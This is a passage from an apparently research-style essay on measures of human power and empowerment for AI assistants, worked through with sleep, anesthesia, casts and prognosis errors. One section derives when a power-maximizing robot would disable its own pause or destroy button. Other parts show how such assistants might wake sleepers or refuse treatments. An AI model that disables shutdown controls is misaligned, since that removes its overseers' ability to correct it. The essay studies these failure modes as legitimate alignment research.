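In one of their examples, each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A state with no way out has a power of 1/2, since the agent must take that state's reward. If the agent can settle in the better of two states, its power is 2/3. If a sleeper will have that choice when she wakes, her power lies between 1/2 and 2/3, and it rises to 2/3 as the discount factor approaches 1, however long she sleeps.

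Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for states one step apart. If an agent can always get from either state to the other in one step, their power differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For a delay of k steps, similar reasoning replaces 1 − γ with 1 − γᵏ, the share of the average that falls within the delay. With one-hour steps, the shares are as follows.

| Discount factor per hour | Weight of eight hours | Weight of eight years |
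|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| 0.999999 | 0.0008% | 6.8% |
| 0.99999999 | 0.000008% | 0.07% |

As the horizon grows without limit, neither delay lowers the score. Unlike the five-step score, this one distinguishes a patient who will wake, and so keeps her power, from one who dies and loses it permanently. But the assistant would also be willing to keep a patient unconscious for eight years if that brought even a tiny permanent improvement.

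Turner and colleagues explain that when the discount factor equals 1, an agent can ignore passing rewards because only the long-run average matters. A single operation drops out of that average, but sleep still counts because it recurs every night and takes up about a third of the hours however far ahead the assistant looks. An assistant that maximized the long-run average of momentary scores would therefore accept the gallbladder operation but still wake the patient after 4.7 hours every night.

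The limit also requires infinite time, but people die. Taken literally, it gives a living person no more power than a dead one, because only the final state counts and everyone ends up in the same one. A total over the years a person has left makes more sense. For someone with 50 years to live, eight hours are 0.002% of that time and eight years are 16%, so a long coma is again much worse than a night's sleep.

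An assistant that does not discount future power also loses nothing by delaying treatment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that an action can gain power at one discount factor and not at another. Impatient agents tend to gather short-term power, and patient agents long-term power. The paper also proves that when the discount factor is 1, an agent that can stay where it is gains as much power by staying as by doing anything else, because it can still reach later whatever it could reach by moving now. Such an assistant would not resist the operation, but it would have no reason to schedule it either, as long as the patient could always have it next year. Real patients get older and sicker while they wait, so the assistant would need to model this decline.

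### Does long-term empowerment already cover the trade-off?

In the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that nearly every long-term goal calls for the same things, such as health, knowledge and wealth, so an AI could help people get these without learning what they want them for. In the discussion below the essay, he specifies that as the discount factor approaches 1, and the future counts almost as much as the present, the plan that maximizes a person's empowerment over time becomes nearly the same as the plan that best serves their values. He says this holds for a wide range of possible values.

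One of several commenters who objected wrote that people do not want maximum empowerment at every moment, because they sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences. The commenter gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree, and also cited the copilot that would not let players land. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI of this kind would have him build up power and never use it.

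Cannell replied that most of these cases are exchanges of one kind of empowerment for another. The tourist spends money and comes back with knowledge and a story to tell friends. He said the lander game was too short, and that hovering was best only for a copilot that did not look far enough ahead. Landing would give the most empowerment if the craft had limited fuel, a crash killed the pilot, and a safe landing let the pilot carry on with a mission for years.

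Counting empowerment over a longer period mostly works for incapacity that a person needs. The gallbladder patient can stay awake today, but the disease may take away far more of her capacity later, and an assistant that took this into account would let the operation go ahead. The same is true of a cast on a broken leg. In both cases, the assistant needs a good model of the illness or injury and a suitable discount factor. The approach works less well for sleep. Long-term empowerment explains why people should sleep at all, but an assistant that maximizes it will wake them as soon as another minute awake adds more to that total than another minute asleep.

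The reply fails when people choose incapacity for other reasons. A woman in labor may ask for an epidural, which can leave her legs numb and weak for hours, because she wants relief from pain. She may have no more capacity afterwards than she would have had without it. A living kidney donor has an operation, spends weeks recovering and ends up with one kidney. Counting the gratitude or social standing the donor might gain as empowerment doesn't solve the problem, because if any benefit can count, the claim that people's choices serve their empowerment can no longer be wrong. A robot that measures control over positions on a grid also couldn't use such a broad definition.

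Cannell accepts that empowerment always favors the long term and that some choices give up empowerment for enjoyment, such as buying an expensive meal and eating it alone. He proposes using empowerment for the long term and learned human preferences for the short term, which he thinks are much easier to model. He also considers lowering the discount factor to match a person's impatience, but warns that lowering it too far would make empowerment diverge from what people value. A commenter doubts that anyone could choose the right cutoff, because one that is too short would make the AI short-sighted and one that is too long would mean it never lets people spend their money.

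Lowering the discount factor would make the assistant object even more strongly to the epidural, because the loss comes first and later gains would count for less.

The claim about the long term is also too strong. Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be best for most goals in worlds with certain symmetries, but they also show that the route to more power isn't always the best one for most goals. In a small example with a discount factor of 1, one route leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the lower-power route is best for two-thirds of randomly chosen goals. Cannell says that the match between empowerment and values holds only for some values and clearly fails for someone who wants to die.

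Using learned preferences for the short term is a sensible way to handle the epidural, since the assistant can ask the patient what she wants. But much of the appeal of empowerment was that an assistant would not need to know what the person wanted. With an epidural, the assistant has to give the patient's request more weight than the fall in her empowerment score, and no choice of horizon or total over time determines how much more.

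## Counting delay, uncertain recovery and lasting loss

An assistant that adds up momentary scores treats an hour of sleep as an hour without power, which only later gains can justify. A recovery-aware measure scores the sleeper by everything she can still reach from her present state, including what she can reach only after waking. Sleep then costs her a delay, while death or a permanent injury costs her the things themselves. (The figures below for sleep, surgery, sedation and casts are illustrations and do not come from published experiments.)

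### States a person can still reach

The simplest such measure is reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues use in their penalties for side effects. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of the average of γᴺ

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state that the agent never reaches contributes zero. When γ is 1, delay doesn't matter and R is the best available chance of ever reaching y. Krakovna and colleagues compute R for the AI agent itself, but a designer could compute it for a patient.

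Suppose a woman sleeps for eight hours and wakes able to do everything she could do before. Without discounting, she can reach the same states asleep as awake, so sleep causes no loss. With a discount factor of 0.99 an hour, sleep multiplies the reachability of each state by 0.99⁸, or 0.923, a loss of 7.7%. If she dies, the reachability of every other state falls to zero with or without discounting.

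This only works if state descriptions leave out the time. If each state includes a clock reading, every passing minute makes earlier states unreachable, whether she sleeps or not. Some losses from passing time are real, though. If she sleeps through her sister's wedding, she cannot attend it the next day.

Surgery is harder to score. Krakovna and colleagues consider a penalty equal to 1 minus the reachability of a comparison state. Any irreversible change brings this penalty to its maximum, so an agent that breaks one vase incurs the same penalty as one that breaks a hundred. If the patient has her gallbladder in the comparison state, removing it incurs the same penalty as killing her.

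Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, the average loss of reachability over all states. They tested both penalties in a grid world where an agent had to move a box out of its way. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Neither push allowed the agent to restore the exact starting arrangement, so the first penalty was the same for both and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

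Relative reachability would still overstate the harm of an operation. Suppose a state consists of twenty yes-or-no facts, one of which is whether the patient has a gallbladder. Before the operation she can reach states with and without a gallbladder, and afterwards she can reach only the half without, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. If a permanent scar is another of the twenty facts, it would halve the states she can reach again. The measure gives the scar and the organ the same weight, and in its usual form it does not count any states she gains by getting well. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but the assistant would then need to know what people value.

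### Goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham avoid much of this problem by counting goals. They define a goal as the set of all states in which the person has what she wanted. The goal of being at home includes states with and without a gallbladder, so she can still reach it after the operation.

They first work out how well a person in state s could attain a goal g:

- If s already satisfies g, then C(s, g) = 1.
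- If s does not satisfy g and nothing more can happen, then C(s, g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

C is therefore a discounted chance of attaining the goal. The average depends on a model of how the person would act if she had that goal, how other people would act and what the robot would do. Reachability assumes the best possible policy, whereas C can account for tiredness and mistakes. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of this rule from six conditions. The conditions leave the exact form open, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one. They require γ to be below 1 because goals can become irrelevant over time.

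The rule calculates a sleeper's C backward from the moment she wakes. If she can attain a goal as soon as she wakes, C is 0.99 one hour before waking, 0.99² two hours before and 0.99⁸ eight hours before, when she falls asleep.

The second step combines the goals into one number, the person's power in bits:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over all goals of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. With ζ equal to 2, a person who can be sure of getting whichever of two outcomes she chooses has 1 bit of power. A person with four possible goals, each of which she would attain half the time if she pursued it, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favor 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetric, in that a person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits and one who gets a random one of them whatever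 she does has −log₂ k.

Suppose the sleeper has 1,024 goals, all of which she could attain at once if she were awake. Awake, she has 10 bits of power. Asleep with eight hours to go, she has

log₂(1,024 × 0.923²) = 9.77 bits

Sleep has cost her 0.23 bits. On the five-step empowerment score it cost her all 5.93.

If a delay of k steps affects every goal equally, the person loses ζ × k × log₂(1/γ) bits, however many goals they have. A person with two goals also loses 0.23 bits, but starts with 1 bit instead of 10.

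Heitzig and Potham also require the possible goals to include at least one that the present state satisfies. That goal adds 1 to the sum, so power never falls below zero. A dead person has zero power, because the only goal left is one that being dead satisfies. The measure therefore distinguishes a deeply anesthetized patient from a dead one, which a short-horizon score cannot do.

### How long is a step?

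The loss of 0.23 bits depends on a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. At 0.99 per minute, eight hours are 480 steps, and the formula gives a loss of 13.9 bits, which is more than the sleeper had. Her score stays above zero because her present state satisfies one goal, but all her goals after waking add only 0.09 bits, so an assistant using this discount factor would score her almost the same as a dead person.

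A discount factor that suits a small simulation could easily be too steep for a robot that makes a decision every second. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of their objective in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it did not know where the person wanted to go. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a goal reached 69 steps later counted half as much, which is ample time in a small grid world. With one decision per second, the same setting would halve the weight of a goal only 69 seconds away, and more distant goals would count even less.

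The usual remedy is to fix the discount for a unit of real time and raise it to the power of the step length. For example, a discount of 0.99 per hour becomes about 0.99983 per minute. The experiments in *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) use this adjustment to keep agents from becoming more short-sighted when they act more often, and *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it makes results depend less on the step length.

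A designer still has to choose one rate for every kind of incapacity. The table gives the loss for someone with 10 bits if all their goals have to wait.

| Discount factor | Time for a goal to lose half its weight | 8 hours of sleep | 1 week of sedation | 6 weeks in a cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 a minute | 69 minutes | Nearly all | All | All |
| 0.99 an hour | 69 hours | 0.23 | 4.87 | All |
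| 0.99 a day | 69 days | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 a week | 69 weeks | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The rate that makes sleep look harmless in the worked example would make a cast look as bad as death. An assistant that deals with fractures needs a rate of about 0.99 a week, and at that rate a night's sleep barely counts as a loss.

### Waking her an hour early

Any penalty for delay, however small, gives the assistant a reason to wake people. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, waking the sleeper one hour early raises her power by 0.03 bits if nothing else changes.

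But waking her early will usually also leave her more tired. An hour's delay multiplies every C by 0.99, and so does a 1% fall in her chance of success, so the assistant gains by waking her only if the lost hour of sleep lowers her chance of attaining her goals by less than 1%. If the factor of 0.99 applies per week instead of per hour, the threshold is about 0.006%. Short nights impair attention, so an assistant with a reasonable model of tiredness should let her sleep. If it were maximizing a total of momentary scores, the lost hour would have to do far more harm before letting her sleep became the better choice.

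An assistant might still wake her to ask whether she wants to keep sleeping. If she can fall asleep again immediately, she loses only a few minutes and briefly becomes able to pursue goals that are possible only at night, such as seeing a meteor shower. To prevent this, the model has to include how hard it is to fall asleep again and how much less restorative interrupted sleep is.

### When recovery is uncertain or incomplete

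If a patient has a 90% chance of waking with all her goals intact and otherwise dies, every C falls by a tenth. With ζ equal to 2, this costs 2 × log₂(1/0.9), or 0.30 bits. Some goals may also be gone for good. If the patient keeps a share f of her goals, she loses log₂(1/f) bits, and ζ makes no difference because those goals drop out of the sum entirely. The three losses add up:

loss = ζk log₂(1/γ) + ζ log₂(1/p) + log₂(1/f)

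Here k is the number of steps until she recovers and p is the chance that she recovers at all. The formula is exact if k and p are the same for every goal and her power stays well above zero.

Suppose a patient on a ventilator will be sedated for a week, has a 70% chance of surviving and, if she survives, will be able to achieve 90% of her goals. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the delay accounts for a loss of 0.20 bits, the risk of death for 1.03 and the lasting damage for 0.15. The largest part, the risk of death, is largely due to her illness. If she would face the same risk and damage without sedation, the assistant should attribute only the delay to the sedative. If she would also be too ill to do anything that week without sedation, it should not attribute the delay to the sedative either.

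The formula also distinguishes two outcomes that look the same in a group average. If every patient regains half of her goals, each loses 1 bit. If half of the patients regain everything and the rest die, each loses 2 bits before the outcome is known, because ζ doubles the loss from uncertainty. A patient might reasonably prefer a guaranteed partial recovery to an even chance of full recovery or death, though some would not.

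Uncertainty about recovery can also give a greedy robot a reason to keep a patient asleep, if it assumes that she can always wake later. The patient with a 90% chance of recovery scores 9.70 bits while asleep. Learning the outcome changes her score to either 10 or zero, an average of 9, so the robot expects a loss of 0.70 bits from finding out. With a discount factor of 0.99 an hour, another hour asleep lowers her score by only 0.03 bits.

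### Deciding on a cast

Suppose someone breaks a leg. Wearing a cast would keep them from pursuing any of their goals for six weeks, after which they could pursue all of them again. Without a cast, they could pursue three quarters of their goals immediately, but the leg would heal badly and they would lose the other quarter permanently.

| Discount factor | Loss with a cast | Loss without a cast | Better choice |
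|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 a week | 0.17 bits | 0.42 bits | Cast |
| 0.97 a week | 0.53 bits | 0.42 bits | No cast |

The assistant switches from accepting the cast to refusing it when the weekly discount factor falls below about 0.976. Small differences in this factor become large over a year, with 0.97 reducing the weight of a goal to 21% and 0.99 reducing it to 59%. An assistant that refused the cast would be discounting the future as steeply as a very impatient person.

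The example is deliberately unfavorable to the cast. A person with a leg in plaster can still read, phone people and do many kinds of work. If only half of the goals have to wait, the loss from the cast is 0.24 bits even at a discount factor of 0.97 a week, and the assistant accepts the cast. If the broken leg would be just as useless at first without plaster, the cast is the better option at any discount factor.

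The figure of a "quarter of all goals" depends on which goals the designer lists. If the designer adds a thousand goals that a person can attain by phone, the goals that require the leg become a much smaller share of the total. The measured lasting loss then shrinks, while a delay that affects every goal counts as much as before. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the result by including more variations of some goals than of others. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, which removes the need for a list but makes the result depend on how finely the model divides the world into states.

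Even an assistant that calculates correctly might not act on the result. Heitzig and Potham do not want their robot to fully maximize its score, because the measure will miss some aspects of power and the model may be wrong. The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where β sets how strongly it favors the best action. In the 2025 experiment, β rose to 5. At 0.99 a week, the cast is better by 0.24 bits. If the robot's scores for the two actions differed by that much, it would still refuse the cast about 30% of the time at β = 5. A hospital would need a much larger β, which would give it less protection against errors in the measure.

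### Pausing and destroying the robot

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button is the clearest formal result on temporary and permanent loss. In their model, a person has y bits of power while the robot is helping and x bits otherwise, a difference of d. A working pause button gives the person one more bit, since they can decide whether the robot runs, and a working destroy button adds another. The robot assigns probability p to the person having it paused at each step, and probability q to the person destroying it.

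When x and y are large, the robot leaves the pause button working if

pγd < 1

It also leaves the destroy button working if

qγ(1 + d(1 − γp)) < 1 − γ

With γ at 0.99 and a loss of 10 bits, the person can keep the robot paused about 10% of the time before it disables the pause button. Heitzig and Potham's numerical simulation, with y at 100 and x at 90, puts the limit at about 9%. The robot leaves the destroy button working only if the chance of its use is below about 0.09% per step. If γ rises to 0.999, the pause limit hardly changes, but the destroy limit becomes ten times stricter, because destruction affects every later step and a higher γ gives those steps more weight.

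These limits are probably too generous. The proof gives a power of y bits the value −y^α, with α negative, but the objective in the same paper uses −2^(−ηP), under which low power weighs much more heavily. (P is the power of everyone together and η sets the aversion to uneven power over time.) With that formula, and with η and the corresponding parameter for inequality between people both set to 1, the pause condition becomes

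pγ(2ᵈ − 1) < 1

For a loss of 10 bits, the person can then pause the robot only about 0.1% of the time, and the limit for destruction falls to about 0.00025% per step. The robot still tolerates a much higher chance of being paused than of being destroyed. But if a patient's breathing depends on a machine that the robot runs, the robot might disable its own pause button.

The same conditions give a rough test for sleep if we treat the person's own body as the thing that goes offline. Someone who sleeps eight hours a day is "paused" a third of the time. A robot would leave them free to sleep under the published condition if the loss from sleep were less than about 3 bits, and under the stricter condition if it were less than about 2. Both conditions would therefore allow sleep at a loss of 0.23 bits but not at 5.93 bits.

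Heitzig and Potham also find that the robot will sometimes ask for confirmation before it carries out an irreversible order, in case the person gave it by mistake. It eventually obeys, because a person whose orders have no effect cannot attain the goals behind them. If people make the wrong choice 10% of the time and discount at 0.99 per step, the robot in the 2026 paper asks once more before acting, and the robot in the 2025 paper asks twice. They differ because only the later version discounts the first round of questions. Either version is close to ordinary medical practice for a patient who has asked for an operation.

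### A rule that power must not fall

A robot could also use power as a limit instead of a goal. Heitzig and Potham describe a version in which the robot helps a person with what they currently want, but may take only actions that do not reduce human power in the long run. An action is permissible if

the average of −2^(−L(s′)) ≥ −2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γ)

L is total power over time, starting from the next state s′, with a penalty for unevenness. The right-hand side is the value of keeping power at its present level forever.

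This rule works well for a person who is already asleep. Her present power is 9.77 bits and will rise to 10 as morning approaches, so the robot may leave her alone. It also has no reason to wake her, since it is not trying to raise her power.

Going to bed, however, would fail the rule. If she has 10 bits while awake and sleep adds nothing to her later power, eight hours of sleep leave the long-run total about 0.01 bits short (with both discounts at 0.99 an hour and all other parameters as before). Strictly applied, the rule would forbid the robot to help her sleep, even by dimming the lights. An epidural would also fail, because it relieves pain without adding any power. A small tolerance would solve both problems. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, for example, the robot could help her to bed but could not take an action that permanently removed a quarter of her goals.

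Heitzig and Potham warn that a related rule, under which long-run power may never decrease, might leave the robot with no permitted action. When a person's health is going to decline, for example, her power may fall whatever the robot does, and then every action, including doing nothing, breaks the rule. Comparing each action with the best one available would avoid this problem, but the robot would be close to maximizing power again.

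### How power relates to empowerment

The person whose two buttons light the wrong lamp one time in ten has an empowerment of 0.53 bits. If her possible goals are to light one lamp or the other, she can attain each with probability 0.9, so her power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, when ζ is 1, and 0.70 bits when ζ is 2. Heitzig and Potham prove that power with ζ equal to 1 is never less than empowerment when a fully rational person makes a single choice and each outcome is a goal.

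Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction. From a person's power I and the number of goals N, they calculate a floor:

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2ᴵ/N

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. (If e is above 1 − 1/N, the floor is zero.) They show that

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behavior ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. All four quantities cover the same stretch of time. Empowerment here is a version in which the person can react to events and every state along the way counts. The floor requires goals that are equally likely and mutually exclusive.

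For the two lamps, e is 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits, which equals the person's empowerment. For the sleeper with 9.77 bits of power, the floor is about 7.9 bits. Her empowerment must be at least that high over a period long enough for her to wake up and attain her goals, but it can still be zero over the next five minutes.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues change the power measure in two ways that affect sleepers. They consider a fixed window of time, within which the discount factor may equal 1, and they drop the requirement that the present state satisfies some goal. Without discounting, a sleeper loses no power if she wakes early enough to attain all her goals within the window. If she wakes after it ends, she can attain none of them and her power is minus infinity. The window therefore has to be longer than the sleep, as does the horizon of n-step empowerment.

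None of the inequalities holds in reverse. The board of useless switches has high empowerment although the person can attain none of her goals. Goal revelation can also be high when a person gets nothing she wants. If the buttons on a patient's bed handset are swapped and she doesn't know it, an observer can still tell from the bed's movements what she is trying to do, but the bed always moves the wrong way.

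In less contrived cases the measures agree moderately well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, and 85% of it showed up as goal revelation. The state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest empowerment in 57.8% of the environments and the highest floor in 41.8%. Every outcome was a possible goal, which makes agreement more likely.

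They conclude that only a measure of attainment guarantees anything about what a person can achieve, but they do not claim that power, goal revelation or empowerment is a safe objective by itself. A robot that maximizes power might, for example, exploit the choice of which goals to count. The guarantee also applies to the person as the robot models her, so it holds for the real patient only as far as the model is accurate.

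### When the forecast is wrong

A momentary score needs only a model of the next few steps, but a recovery-aware measure depends on a medical prognosis. An error in the prognosis therefore causes an error in the score.

The error in a patient's estimated power depends on the ratio between the estimated and true chances of recovery. An assistant that estimates 80% when the truth is 90% undervalues the patient's power by 0.34 bits, while one that estimates 20% when the truth is 40% undervalues it by 2 bits. The measure is therefore most sensitive to errors about patients with poor chances, for whom prognosis is often least reliable.

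Doctors make such predictions when they decide whether to continue life support. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 people in a coma after resuscitation. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, and a panel of 38 experts judged that 913 of them (63.8%) had had some chance of recovery. The chance may often have been small, and nobody can check the experts' judgments, because nobody can observe what would have happened with full life support.

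Research on brain injuries suggests a similar bias. *Neurological Outcome Beyond the ICU in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury* describes a study that matched patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment with similar patients whose treatment continued. The comparison suggested that a substantial proportion of those who died might have survived and become partly independent within a year. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review, cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on a standard coma scale had a good outcome six months later.

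An assistant trained on hospital records could inherit this pessimism. Patients whose doctors give up on them die, so the records appear to confirm that such patients never recover. The assistant would then assign similar patients almost no power and have little reason to keep treating them. Heitzig and Potham raise the general problem that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. They suggest using the model to predict what would happen under a different decision, but it can do that well only if some comparable patients received the other treatment.

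Waiting is one safeguard against a poor early estimate. The same review reports that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends putting off decisions about withdrawing treatment for at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury. For an assistant that discounts at 0.99 a day, three more days reduce the discounted value by only 0.09 bits, far less than the 2 bits that a poor early estimate can leave out.

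Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models, which they call "wishful thinking." Suppose an assistant predicts every morning that a patient will wake in a week. At 0.99 a day, she scores 9.80 bits on the first day and still scores 9.80 a year later, although she has never woken. The formula always uses the predicted delay, so the error can't be detected from the score alone. The assistant would also have to keep a record of its predictions and lower its estimate each time she failed to wake.

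## Capacity that is kept but cannot be used

A dispositional measure counts capacity that a person has now but cannot use, so it can score the present moment without a prognosis. A sleeping pianist cannot play, for example, but few people would say that she loses the ability every night and regains it every morning.

In *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguishes possessing knowledge from exercising it, and compares sleep to possessing knowledge without using it. He also thinks it absurd to describe a builder as altered when he uses his skill to build. Going back to work after a night's sleep doesn't change a builder the way learning to build did.

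A philosopher on the website AskPhilosophers applies the same idea to anesthesia. The philosopher has the potential to learn Russian but no capacity to speak it. While asleep or under anesthesia, the philosopher keeps the capacity to do multiplication tables, because the brain organization that makes multiplication possible is still in place.

### Being able in general and being able now

Philosophers call an ability "specific" if the person can use it in her present circumstances, and "general" if she has it whether or not those circumstances let her use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player, who has the specific ability to serve when she is standing on the service line with a racquet and a ball, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court and has no racquet.

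N-step empowerment is closer to a measure of specific ability than general ability. On the no-effect reading, a tennis player who falls asleep on the service line scores zero, although her general ability to serve is unchanged.

According to a long-standing conditional account of ability, a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Keith Lehrer's counterexample is a man with a pathological aversion to small red candies, perhaps because they remind him of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. Similarly, a sleeper might reach the door if she tried to walk there, but she cannot try. The free-controller reading of empowerment has the same weakness because it assumes that somebody is choosing.

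The conditional can also be false of a person who has the ability. A good golfer may try an easy putt and miss, but she can still putt. Similarly, a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam would not break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say the packing masks the fragility. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* makes the same point about a vase in bubble wrap and adds that abilities, like fragility, can lie dormant.

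A cast on a healthy leg is a clear case of masking, because it surrounds the leg without changing its structure. Anesthesia is a less clear case, because the drug acts inside the brain. Kadri Vihvelin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, defines narrow abilities as those that depend only on a person's internal constitution. An anesthetized patient differs internally from a waking one, so she may lack the narrow ability to count aloud. Vihvelin allows that such a patient can still have the general ability, as long as she has the narrow one at most other times.

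A glass that would turn to steel just before anything struck it is fragile now, but it would lose its fragility before it could break. Philosophers call this finking. A hospital could do something similar with a pump that gives a patient more sedative whenever her brain activity suggests that she is about to wake. The pump would leave her brain intact but keep her from ever using it.

Michael Fara proposes that a person has an ability in given circumstances if she is disposed to succeed when she tries in those circumstances. Randolph Clarke objects that this describes something weaker than ability. If an obstacle would stop a person from acting, and neither the obstacle nor its effect is up to her, she may still have the capacity, but whether she uses it is not up to her. The patient on the pump fits this description. A defender of Fara can reply that the patient has the general ability and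 lacks only the specific one. That seems right, but then a score based on general ability leaves out something the patient would care about.

### The sleeping person in the ethics of killing

Nearly everyone believes it is wrong to kill someone who is in a dreamless sleep. Some philosophers have tried to explain the wrongness of killing by what the victim is thinking, feeling or wanting at the time. But if killing were wrong only because it frustrates a desire the victim has in mind, killing the sleeper would not be wrong, so the account has to change. Most of this debate concerns abortion, and philosophers who disagree about the fetus still agree that killing the sleeper is wrong.

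In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), Michael Tooley starts from the idea that a right to something depends on wanting it, so if a person wants X, others are obliged not to take it away. He sees that this would permit someone to steal a man's car, or kill him, while he slept. He therefore adds that others can also violate a person's right to X if the person would want X now were they not temporarily unconscious. He makes similar exceptions for people who are emotionally unbalanced and people who have been conditioned to want the absence of X. He still requires the person to have the concepts that the desire involves, and he assumes that sleepers keep them.

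David Boonin thinks that sleepers still have the desire to live. Lovering (2003), in a review of Boonin's *A Defense of Abortion*, explains that Boonin separates occurrent desires, which a person is consciously entertaining, from dispositional ones, which a person has without thinking about them. A temporarily comatose adult still wants to live in the dispositional sense, as does someone absorbed in a crossword. Boonin also counts ideal desires, which are those a person would have if their actual desires had formed under better conditions. A suicidal teenager can therefore have an ideal desire to live.

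Don Marquis rejects both approaches. In *Why Abortion is Immoral* (1989), he argues that killing is wrong mainly because it takes away the experiences, activities and projects that would have made up the victim's future. He imagines that an accident leaves him totally unconscious for a month and that he then recovers. Killing him during that month would make him a victim, even though he could not think or feel anything at the time. Marquis also argues that a patient's recent past is irrelevant. If she has a valuable future, it is wrong to kill her whether she has just been in pain, in a coma or enjoying life.

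These positions roughly match two kinds of measure. Tooley and Boonin look for something the sleeper has now, as a dispositional measure does, while Marquis looks at her future, as a recovery-aware measure does. All three agree about an ordinary sleeper, because she still has the desires she had before falling asleep and also has a future.

Boonin's and Marquis's accounts give different answers about someone who has never been awake. Secular Pro-Life, an advocacy group that opposes abortion, raises the case of Alice, a baby born in a temporary coma after a brain injury in the womb. Boonin's account requires some actual desire, because he thinks that a being with no actual desires has no desires of any kind, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *A Defense of Abortion* explains. If Alice has never been conscious, she has none. On Marquis's account, her future is enough to make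 killing her wrong. Whatever one concludes about Alice's rights, her case shows that a temporarily unconscious person may have no earlier capacity to keep.

These arguments are about killing, which ends all of a person's capacities, so they don't establish that an hour of sleep is harmless. One can consistently hold that killing a sleeper is wrong and that her sleep is a small loss.

### A score under reference conditions

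No published version of empowerment seems to count kept capacity, but the philosophy of ability suggests how to build one. John Maier proposes that to have a general ability is to have the specific ability under a certain range of circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a general template: a person can do something if she does it in some possible situation that meets a condition C. A designer can choose C and compute the usual score there:

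K(s) = Eₙ(r(s))

Here s is the person's actual state, and r(s) is the same state changed only as far as necessary to make her awake, undrugged and out of plaster. Her body, skills and surroundings otherwise stay as they are. (This measure and its scores are illustrations, on the same grid and with the same five-step horizon as before.)

A healthy sleeper has K = 5.93 bits, the same as when she is awake, however long she sleeps. K is also 5.93 bits for a healthy person under general anesthesia, even if she has also been given a neuromuscular blocker, because r(s) removes both drugs. Under the free-controller reading, that patient scored zero. A dead person still scores zero, because her immobility isn't caused by a drug or a plaster cast.

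Sleep does not lower K, even when it is optional. An assistant that maximized K would gain nothing by waking someone after 4.7 hours or interrupting a pleasant evening nap. It would also accept the epidural, which an assistant that maximized the totals over time could not.

Sleep can even increase K. The woman who needs two steps to cover one cell until she has slept has a K of only 3.70 when she goes to bed, because being awake would not make her rested. Her K rises to 5.93 as she recovers during the night. An assistant that looked ahead to the morning would let her sleep until she had recovered, and after that it would have no preference between letting her sleep and waking her.

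For a person with a broken leg in a cast, K depends on how far the bone has healed. In the first week, removing the cast would not let the person walk, so K is 3.46 bits, the same as the momentary score. By this measure, all of the loss comes from the fracture rather than the cast. Once the bone has healed, K rises to 5.93 bits, while the momentary score stays at 3.46 until someone removes the cast.

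During surgery, the gallbladder patient's K stays at 5.93 when the anesthetic takes effect but falls when the surgeon opens her abdomen, because she could not walk around the room with an open wound even if she were awake. A greedy robot that used K would let the anesthetist inject the drug and then try to stop the surgeon. It would still have to look ahead to her recovery to accept the operation.

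In intensive care, K separates the effect of the sedative from the effect of the illness. If a patient would be too weak to leave her bed even without the sedative, her score is low because of the weakness. Reaching the same answer with a recovery-aware measure requires estimating what would have happened without the drug. K requires only an estimate of what she could do now without it, which may be easier but is still a medical judgment.

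### Kept capacity and predicted recovery

For an ordinary night's sleep, K and a recovery-aware measure nearly agree. Two less ordinary cases separate them.

In one hypothetical case, someone will kill a sleeping woman before she wakes. She can still play the piano in Aristotle's sense, but she will never play again. In another, a patient cannot move at all because her nerves have stopped working, and they will take six weeks to regrow. She will be able to walk then, but she has no hidden ability to walk now, because walking requires those nerves.

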